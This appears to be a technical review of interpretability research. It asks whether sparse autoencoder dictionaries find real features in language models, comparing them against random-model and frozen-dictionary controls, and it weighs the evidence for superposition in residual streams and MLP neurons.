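A language model wrote a description of 100 latents from each dictionary. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the trained version and the randomized ones got similar scores, while the version with fresh noise stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result for one layer. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. (The share of loss recovered is no use here, because a random model predicts text terribly with or without the dictionary.)

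One measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues looked at how a latent's activation is divided among different tokens. If token t accounts for a share qₜ of it, the entropy is

−Σ qₜ ln qₜ

Token entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and about 3 for one that responds equally to 20. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, so later latents were less tied to particular tokens. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and did not increase in this way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since the version with fresh noise also had high entropy. It is harder to get a latent from a random network that both responds to many tokens and is easy to describe.

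### How a random network produces clear latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. In matrix form, the additive model is x = Dz, with the feature values in z and the feature directions as the columns of D. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same sparse features remain. A nonlinearity complicates this, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the pattern was still visible after a random two-layer MLP.

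The second explanation is that random layers create or strengthen sparse structure. To test this, the researchers fitted dictionaries to artificial data with known sparse features and to Gaussian vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same accuracy, the dictionaries could describe the sparse data much more sparsely than the Gaussian vectors. This difference nearly disappeared after both datasets had passed through a random MLP, which suggests that the MLP's outputs can be described fairly sparsely regardless of its inputs. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP. The paper leaves open which explanation matters more in transformers.

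The first explanation implies that even an untrained model can meet the definition of superposition. Pythia-6.9B has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If each token is given a random direction, the typical overlap between two of them is 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and even the closest pair overlaps by only about 0.1. One token is present at each position, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 can identify it every time. The untrained embeddings therefore represent about twelve times as many features as they have dimensions, with overlapping directions and a simple readout. Because this superposition exists before training, a test of learned superposition has to count features other than which token is present.

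### Replies and sharper comparisons

Latents that respond to a single token may also explain the similar description scores. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum thread about the result, a commenter points out that such latents are the easiest to describe, and that all the example latents from a random model in the paper's appendix were of this kind. If so, a dictionary can raise its average score by having many trivial latents. This is compatible with the paper, since Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that dictionaries capture more in trained models, not that they capture nothing more.

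Board games allow a better test because the experimenters know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues report a study by Karvonen and others, who trained a transformer on lists of chess moves and asked whether dictionary latents could identify the position of the pieces. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at rebuilding the board, against 0.01 for dictionaries fitted to a random transformer. Surface clues had to be removed, because at an early layer where probes found little information about the board, dictionaries scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they did not. The contrast between trained and random models may not carry over to language. Heap and colleagues note that words for rare concepts are themselves rare, so text already contains sparse features that match meanings, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

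*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches language models for features in the raw coordinates, without a dictionary. The same search on randomly initialized models found none of 175 test features in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in Mistral 7B. Scores on the random models were still above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings. The paper used only one random initialization per model. Even so, the comparison shows that random language models do not pass every test of interpretability, so the near tie in description scores is better evidence about those scores than about trained models.

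### Recovering features that the experimenters planted

Another way to check a dictionary is to fit it to artificial vectors whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the dictionaries the right number of latents and level of sparsity, which are unknown for a language model. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

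In the simple version, where every feature was equally common, a top-k dictionary recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each vector, found 3 out of 3,200.

The other version was closer to language, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k dictionary recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them for common features.

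The researchers drew each feature's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·², so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. Because of this long tail of rare features, a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data while failing to recover the great majority of features.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that features would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real features are correlated. But their data look harder than a real model's in another respect, because active features interfere with each other more. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, each of strength 1 and in a random direction, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A linear readout with exactly the right directions would then show about 40 absent features as at least as strong as a typical present one. The same calculation gives about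 5 for the paper's tests on a real model, which had 160 active latents out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions. Interference can't fully explain the low recovery, since the top-k dictionary worked despite it when all features were equally common. But the 7 to 9% figure comes from one artificial setting and isn't an estimate of the recovery rate in language models.

The long-tailed result is also less damaging to the case for superposition than it sounds. Seven percent of 3,200 is 224 true directions, more than twice the number of dimensions, so even the weaker dictionaries had found enough to prove that the data contained superposition. But without knowing the true directions in advance, nobody could have told which of the 3,200 latents were correct.

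### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized the dictionary instead. In the *frozen decoder* control, the latents' decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns when to use them. The *frozen encoder* control fixes the encoder directions at their random starting values and trains the rest of the dictionary. In the *soft-frozen decoder* control, each latent's decoder direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

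The researchers tested these controls on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions. In their main comparison, the controls scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for trained dictionaries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test replaces the values of some latents at "Paris", in a sentence such as "Paris is in France", with their values at "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well everything else is preserved.

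Those three numbers do not come from a single control. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
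| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the fully frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen one. With the fully frozen decoder, editing falls to 0.55. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for making the intended change and 1 for preserving the rest. Relative to that baseline, the fully frozen decoder loses most of the trained dictionary's advantage.

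That baseline also explains why the other two test sites add little evidence about editing. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries score only 0.51 to 0.53. One control in Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Shi and colleagues likewise treat layer 12 as the informative comparison.

The soft-frozen control is only partly random, because training can turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it, but turning that direction 37 degrees toward the feature raises the similarity to about 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a chosen feature, and conclude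 that the control can't align closely with features. They are right about close alignment, but the control can still learn substantial partial alignment.

Their own check with tighter limits is more convincing. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which lets each direction turn by only 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. So useful edits do not require latents that point almost exactly along individual features. But freezing the directions lowered the score to about 0.56, so learning within those 18 degrees still matters a good deal. Many small adjustments may add up to useful directions without any one latent matching a feature.

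Probing depends much less on the decoder's directions because a probe uses only how active each latent is. The encoder determines this activity, and it can still learn freely when only the decoder is frozen. Description scores are also based only on activity. Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter control for these measures, and it did worse than freezing the decoder, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Some of these latents still had sensible descriptions, presumably because a random direction in a trained model's activations can pick up real patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same with random directions in BERT.

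Trained dictionaries had a significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for editing, with three training runs each. The advantage is clearer on a harder causal task, in which GPT-2 has to name the right person in a sentence, much like the Alice and Bob test. Shi and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries at controlling the answer with a few edits. High scores on standard benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found a model's features, but learned directions do affect what the dictionary can do.

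### Whether separate training runs agree

If activations are sums of particular directions, two dictionaries fitted to the same activations should find many of the same directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair latents across the two dictionaries as closely as possible. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

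Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents fitted to Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run. Many of these were hard to describe, but one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. A single run evidently misses some interpretable directions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

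Agreement depends heavily on the type of dictionary and how long it is trained. Larger dictionaries agreed less, those trained longer agreed more, and those with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k ones. These differences may explain some of the more favorable reports. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust across two random seeds. Shi and colleagues add that this holds for some of its training objectives, but that dictionaries trained purely to preserve the model's output learned different features in each run. They also cite two small GPT-2 dictionaries, each with 3,072 latents, in which 94% of latents had a match.

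Comparing two runs can't show whether a latent appears nearly always or only half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 top-k dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They required only the decoder directions to match. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable ones, reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share leveled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

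Removing a sample of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

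As a group, unstable latents occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had generic directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The dictionaries found the 80 reliably, but individual latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With that many directions in a plane, several different sets of latents fit almost equally well. An unstable latent can therefore reflect something real in the model that no single set of directions describes best.

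The same team also fitted dictionaries to a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly. This is the clearest result so far in favor of dictionaries, because it uses a random model and finds a large difference. But the size of the dictionary may exaggerate that difference. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in the dictionary. If a random network mostly carries token identities, dictionaries from different runs might cover different tokens or group them differently, and so disagree even though the token directions are definite. A test with more latents than tokens would help settle this.

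### Dictionary probes and ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dictionaries help in training probes. If a latent stands for a concept, a probe that uses a few latents should learn that concept from fewer or worse examples than a probe that has to find the right direction in the raw activations. The researchers assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page, and used published dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

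To keep the comparison fair, they chose among several kinds of probe by performance on validation data, as a practitioner might, and tested whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved results on new data. With plenty of examples, this method selected a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding dictionary probes also did not improve average performance with as few as two training examples, or with very unequal numbers of yes and no examples. For noisy labels and for test data unlike the training data, the researchers compared a dictionary probe directly with logistic regression. The dictionary probe did no better on noisy labels and often did worse on the changed data.

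A latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences did much worse on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent had a clear meaning, but it was too narrow for the task.

An early advantage for dictionaries also shrank under a better comparison. The dictionary probe outperformed the ordinary probe on about 20% of tasks when the dictionary probe could use every token of a passage and the ordinary probe could use only the last one. When the ordinary probe could also use the whole passage, the figure dropped to about 9%.

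These results weaken a practical argument for dictionaries, but they are little evidence for or against superposition, because a layer full of superposed features could produce the same results. A linear probe on the raw activations can use any direction, including one that overlaps with thousands of others, whereas a dictionary probe loses whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

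### Counting only the latents that reappear

Given these controls, a wide dictionary with good reconstruction and clear descriptions is not enough to show that a model has learned as many features as the dictionary has latents. A narrower argument can still be made from the latents that reappear across runs. The table below gives their number, calculated as their share times the dictionary size. The first two rows use agreement between two runs, and the last uses latents that recur in at least 95% of the other runs.

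| Model and vector | Dimensions | Latents | Latents that reappear | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MLP output | 768 | 32,768 | About 13,800 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 4,096 | 131,072 | About 39,000 | 10 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 768 | 16,384 | About 8,600 | 11 |

Chance can't explain margins this large, because two random directions in 768 dimensions essentially never have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Something about the activations leads independent runs to the same directions, which far outnumber the dimensions.

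Latents that reappear across runs still need not be separate features. In the example of a year represented as a circle, two runs might each produce 52 evenly spaced latents, but at different points around the circle. Every latent in one run would lie within about 3.5 degrees of a latent in the other, for a cosine similarity above 0.99. All 52 would count as reproducible, though the model represents the year with only two numbers. Combinations such as "green square" could also reappear, because the same training objective favors them in every run. Some of the stable latents surely just identify tokens, which can be told apart even from random embeddings.

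None of this is evidence that superposition is absent. Shi and colleagues stress that superposition is a property of how a model assigns features to directions, while most of these failures come from the tools used to find those features. They give a case in which a dictionary distorts two features even though the features are perpendicular and the layer has room for both. If one feature appears only together with the other, the sparsity penalty favors a combined latent, as with the green square, and the more general latent then does not activate where the specific one is active. The same error could occur in a crowded layer, so finding it does not show whether the layer is crowded.

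A stronger count would include only latents that reappear across runs, have no counterpart in a random model, respond to more than one token, and change the output in ways other latents don't. In GPT-2's residual stream, 769 such latents would be enough, or about 9% of the stable latents found there. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to such a count, but they measured the effects of latents in large groups, which can't show that each latent has a different effect.

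## Separating storage in the residual stream from computation in MLP layers

The counts of stable latents come from the residual stream and MLP outputs, which are vectors of the same width that hold features the model has already computed. A model could store ten features per dimension in these vectors and still compute each feature in its own neuron. Showing that MLP neurons compute features in superposition therefore requires separate evidence, and some of the best recent work on neurons suggests that they don't.

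### What a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens proves

One argument that the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions is based on the size of GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The model has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary but 768 dimensions in its residual stream. After the last layer, it scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector, and its top prediction is the token with the largest score. According to this argument, if every token can be the top prediction, the final vector must represent 50,257 features.

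Two dimensions would be enough for any of the 50,257 tokens to get the highest score. If the output vectors were spaced evenly around a unit circle and the final vector were a unit vector pointing at the token to predict, that token would score 1. Every other token would score the cosine of its angle to that token, which is less than 1. But all the scores would depend on the same two numbers, so they couldn't be set or read separately.

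Only neighboring tokens on the circle can tie for the highest score, so the circle fails when any other pair has to tie. If "he" and "she" are on opposite sides, a final vector that scores them equally must score both at zero, and a token halfway between them scores highest.

Two more dimensions remove even this limit. Give the token at angle t the output vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). For any two tokens, at angles a and b, consider the score

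−(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b))

This expression is 0 for those two tokens and negative for all others. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so some final vector produces exactly this ranking. In the same way, 2k dimensions let any k tokens tie for first place, however large the vocabulary. With 768 dimensions, any 384 tokens can tie.

These arrangements work only with extreme precision. On the circle, the second-highest score is about eight billionths below the highest. With random directions in 768 dimensions, the second-highest score would typically be around 0.15, compared with 1 for the highest. If ten random token vectors are added, the interference in reading any one token has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates nearly all present tokens from absent ones. Ten vectors on the circle add up to a single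 point in the plane, which makes it impossible to identify the original ten.

A model's ability to predict every token doesn't show that its final vector has a separately readable value for each one. Input embeddings give a slightly better argument for separate values, since a probe can identify the current token from them. But this works even with random embeddings, before any training, and only requires recognizing one token at a time.

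### Reasons to expect crowded storage

Some interpretability researchers think experiments weren't needed to show that the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, because a working transformer deals with far more words, people and facts than that. In their view, one feature per dimension was never a serious possibility, and the surprising proposal was that single neurons might each have a single meaning.

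This is a sensible starting point, but a model can tell many things apart without a separate direction for each, as the circle shows. Much of the dictionary evidence is also about sparsity. If latents are easier to describe than principal components, this suggests that the model's features are rarely active, not that they outnumber the dimensions. Concluding that they do requires a plausible prediction about training, that it would not leave dimensions idle most of the time when they could hold more features.

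Counting neurons provides a better argument. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If more than 4,096 of those neurons wrote separate features that later layers could read, the residual stream would hold features in superposition even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Evidence that neurons have single meanings therefore strengthens the case for superposition in the residual stream. The argument still depends on the neurons writing different features, since several could write the same feature or combinations of a few underlying quantities.

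### Why sharing a nonlinearity is harder

Storing features in the residual stream only requires adding vectors. The resulting interference is also a sum, and a readout direction can often avoid the worst of it. But a neuron in an MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to its total input, so its output doesn't show which features contributed. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 0.5) when it should respond only if at least one of two unrelated features exceeds 0.5. If both features are at 0.4, the neuron outputs 0.3, the same as when f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0, where it should respond. Any error that other neurons don't correct passes to the next layer.

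Computing features also takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must output d′ pairwise ANDs in a specified order. The AND of two features is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights need about d′ log d′ bits to specify one. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, d′ can be at most about m²/log m. But m dimensions can store exponentially many features if only a few are active at once.

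Under this limit, ignoring constants, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features, which leaves plenty of room for neuron superposition. The limit applies to a design that must handle every order, so a particular function may need fewer neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes a layer in which each neuron helps compute the ANDs of many pairs of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are present. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both inputs. The obvious method instead uses a separate neuron for each AND, computing ReLU(x + y − 1).

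For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each input connects to each neuron with a probability of 5%. The inputs form 499,500 pairs. The two inputs in a pair share 25 neurons on average, and an average neuron is connected to both inputs of about 1,250 pairs. In the formula n/m = s/r, s is 1,250 and r is 25, so the layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron. If one member of a pair is present along with one unrelated input, about 5% of the pair's neurons activate by mistake, and the reading is about 0.05 instead of 0. The method depends heavily on sparsity, because the reading rises to about 0.45 with nine unrelated inputs.

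The inputs also have to be stored well enough to compute with. Hänni and colleagues show that a linear probe can classify two features perfectly even when no MLP layer could make their AND linearly separable, because the gap between a feature's present and absent values can be arbitrarily small. To compute over many layers, they add layers that correct the accumulated error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments that found signs of such feature-specific error correction in large language models. This would be a useful clue to computation in superposition, though a model could also correct errors in stored features without sharing neurons between them.

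None of this gives a realistic estimate of how much a language model could compute. Shi and colleagues point out that the guaranteed width for a million inputs contains a factor of about 25 billion. No language model has a layer that wide, although the construction needs fewer neurons than the 500 billion required for one per pair.

### Random layers already contain pairwise ANDs

One way to look for computation in superposition is to test whether linear probes can recover more ANDs from a layer than it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights passes this test, so passing it doesn't show that a layer learned to compute the ANDs.

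Suppose inputs x and y each affect every neuron through a random weight, and the neurons have no bias. To detect whether both inputs are present, we can take the average output of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtract the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only x is present, the sign of y's weight makes no difference, so both groups have about the same average and the result is about 0. If both are present, their effects add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the averages after the ReLU are then about 0.80 and 0.33, so dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a reading near 1. The noise in this reading shrinks as the layer gets wider.

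The same neurons work for every pair, but they are grouped differently each time. A successful probe therefore shows that a nonlinear layer has mixed its inputs, but not that the model learned to compute any particular AND. This objection is weaker against the three "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, because the random readout has to average out its noise over the whole layer.

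*The Ball and the Box* (2026) concludes that having far fewer dimensions than features is compatible with several mechanisms, so it does not by itself identify computation in superposition. The paper proves that if at most k inputs are present, about 2k coordinates can carry all their pairwise ANDs, with one threshold unit to read each AND. This arrangement doesn't rely on the nearly perpendicular directions that most accounts of superposition assume.

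### What training finds in small networks

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Researchers have tested this mainly in toy networks, with mixed results. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the AND task with neurons as the bottleneck and found dense circuits instead of the sparse random connections in the construction.

A second line of work began when Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 rare features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it appeared to be computing in superposition.

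*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) challenged this interpretation. According to Shi and colleagues, it showed that the network's fixed random embedding had changed the target to ReLU(f) + Mf, where M mixes the features linearly. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set M to zero, so the network had probably exploited the mixing.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network trained with squared error again handled half the features and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power of the error it learned all 100 about equally well. The study measured how evenly the network learned the features with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean, which is exactly 1 if half the errors are zero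 and the other half are equal. It was 0.999 for squared error and less than 0.05 for every exponent above 2 that the study tried.

Shi and colleagues report that the fourth-power network spreads each feature over five to seven neurons, and that each neuron takes part in 10 to 12 features. In every pair tested, moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons made the network output the second feature. This is much better evidence than a low loss, because it tests the proposed mechanism directly.

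The exponent in the loss determines how much error shared computation can introduce and still be better than ignoring some features. If ignoring a feature gives an error of 1, ignoring half the features gives a mean squared error of one half. Making an equal error e on all of them is better if e² is below one half, so e has to be less than 0.71. Under the fourth power, e only has to be less than 0.84. Language models are trained to minimize the negative log probability of the next token, rather than either of these losses. The toy experiments show that training can produce shared computation, but not whether it does so in a language model.

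### Factual recall

Factual recall looks like a good place to find shared neurons, because a language model stores many facts and rarely needs more than a few at once. Google DeepMind researchers studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls an athlete's sport and found that independent detectors in a single layer could not explain it. They then tested a two-stage explanation, which they called "hash and lookup". Early layers would turn each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, even names that share a token. Later neurons would then recognize these vectors and add the sport to the residual stream.

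The evidence was mixed. If a layer treats a name as the sum of its tokens, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should add up to the same vector as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". Hashing would break this pattern completely, and the MLP layers went 60 to 70% of the way there. But pure hashing would treat known and unknown names alike, and the MLP outputs were larger for known names. Probes for the athlete's sport also improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, whereas under pure hashing they should have been no better than chance until the lookup stage. The team rejected the strict version of the explanation and found the looser version very hard to test.

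The experiment had too few facts to demonstrate superposition by itself. It covered about 1,500 athletes, while the five MLP layers involved have more than 50,000 neurons. Superposition would be necessary only if those neurons also handled many other facts, which the team expected but did not count.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report much more localized recall. For each of 200 popular people and places, they looked for an "entity cell", the neuron whose activation was strongest and most consistent across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these cells were in the first six layers. The team then multiplied each cell's activation by a negative number to reverse its effect. For 131 of the 200 entities, this damaged recall of facts about that entity without disrupting the model generally. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced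 a normalized recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996.

They also tried to restore a missing entity by replacing its name in a question with "X", giving the model an average entity vector at that position, and activating that entity's neuron. On questions the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. An entity's neuron usually also responded to misspellings, acronyms and translations of its name.

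This counts against the idea that recognizing an entity always takes a large group of neurons. However, the causal results were weaker in the study's six other models. The entities were also popular, and the toy models would give popular entities their own dimensions too. Comparing an entity with other famous ones can't rule out that its neuron also helps recognize many obscure people. To contradict neuron superposition, researchers would have to show that these neurons have no such additional uses.

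*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proposes that the MLP may select facts stored elsewhere rather than store them itself. In the transformers it studied, each subject's embedding holds all of that subject's facts in superposition, and the MLP selects the one needed to answer the question. To test this, the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones, wrote these into the embeddings, and left the MLP unchanged. The model still answered many questions correctly without retraining. In such a model, the MLP neurons only need to select each type of fact, even though each embedding stores many facts in superposition.

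This weakens the argument that a model must use neuron superposition if it knows more people than it has neurons. The question remains open for names like "Michael Jordan", which have no single embedding, so earlier layers must first combine their tokens.

### Small groups of neurons that control a behavior

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, it should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and held all the others at their average activation. Let D be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They measured the *faithfulness* of a group as

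(D with only the group − D with no neurons) / (D with the full model − D with no neurons)

A value of 1 means the group preserves the whole preference. A reverse test removed the group and kept everything else, to check that the preference disappeared. The model has 458,752 neurons, but about 100 were enough to control the behavior, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The counts of 100 and 200 treat the same neuron at different positions in the sentence as separate neurons.

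In this test, neurons were as sparse as the latents of SAEs with eight times as many latents as dimensions. Earlier work had found neurons much worse, partly because its baseline was the coordinates of the MLP layer's *output*, which are not neurons and have no special axes. Switching to neurons made the groups of units about a hundred times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE latents.

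Circuit analysis with neurons also worked for a question that requires two steps, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing one "say a capital" neuron could flip the top answer from the capital to the state. Selecting the 23 neurons by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is, but the interventions show that single neurons can have large and sensible effects.

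These results show that r, the number of neurons per feature, can be small, which is consistent with neuron superposition. Because n/m = s/r, where s is the number of features each neuron helps represent, a smaller r means a higher ratio of features to neurons for any given s. To contradict superposition, s would have to be small too, and Arora and colleagues did not measure what else the 200 neurons do. They suggest that the gated MLP layers in current models, whose neurons have two poles, may have let models pack in more features without losing sparsity. The results do contradict the common assumption that researchers need a dictionary to find sparse circuits.

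Subject-verb agreement is a common task with a precise answer, so it may be unusual. Shilov and colleagues searched for small groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. They recorded the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that were influential together unusually often, and divided the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons. They then tested each community on new prompts. It passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while setting nearly all other neurons in the same layers to zero largely preserved the prediction.

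A community can be as small as the six neurons for words after "an", which are in six different layers. The test kept those six and four general-purpose neurons, and set the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers to zero. Most predictions barely changed. The general-purpose neurons rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The six neurons partly duplicate one another. Such redundancy makes a behavior more robust, but it uses neurons that could have computed something else, whereas superposition saves neurons.

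Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled communities. A single community explained twelve or more layers on 3.3% of prompts. Many communities complete common phrases, suppress a particular token, or handle formatting and grammar.

The other 90% of prompts may depend on larger groups, or the method may have missed their communities. It looked only at the last position of each prompt and needed many examples of a behavior to find it. It also put each neuron in only one community at each level of detail, so it was poorly suited to finding neurons that take part in several behaviors. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may reserve neurons for frequent computations with precise answers because this reduces interference. The superposition hypothesis also predicts this, so the communities don't contradict the hypothesis,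 but they do limit where we should expect neurons to be shared.

### Transcoder latents that match single neurons

A *transcoder* is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer. Like an SAE, it has latents, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents should reflect what the layer computes. If the layer spreads each computation across several neurons, many latents should correspond to combinations of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many correspond to single neurons instead. They called a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched the same neuron's, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately.

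In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the neuron-like latents made up only 6 to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83% of all latent activations. They also best matched how the real layer responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and the neuron-like latents alone each scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05.

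Their most relevant result for the superposition question comes from training pairs of transcoders from different random starts. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, dictionaries of 32,000 latents had 9,800 in common. With a million latents, the number rose to only 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 poles, and its output is 2,560 numbers wide. The same 22,000 latents therefore amount to:

| What the latents share | Size | Stable latents per unit |
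|---|---|---|
| Output dimensions | 2,560 | 8.6 |
| Neurons | 10,240 | 2.1 |
| Neuron poles | 20,480 | 1.1 |

If the stable latents were all separate features, the layer's output would have heavy superposition but its neurons would have very little. Two features per neuron is technically superposition, but a mild form in which each pole of the neuron represents a different feature. This is the strongest evidence in this group against heavy neuron superposition, at least in that layer.

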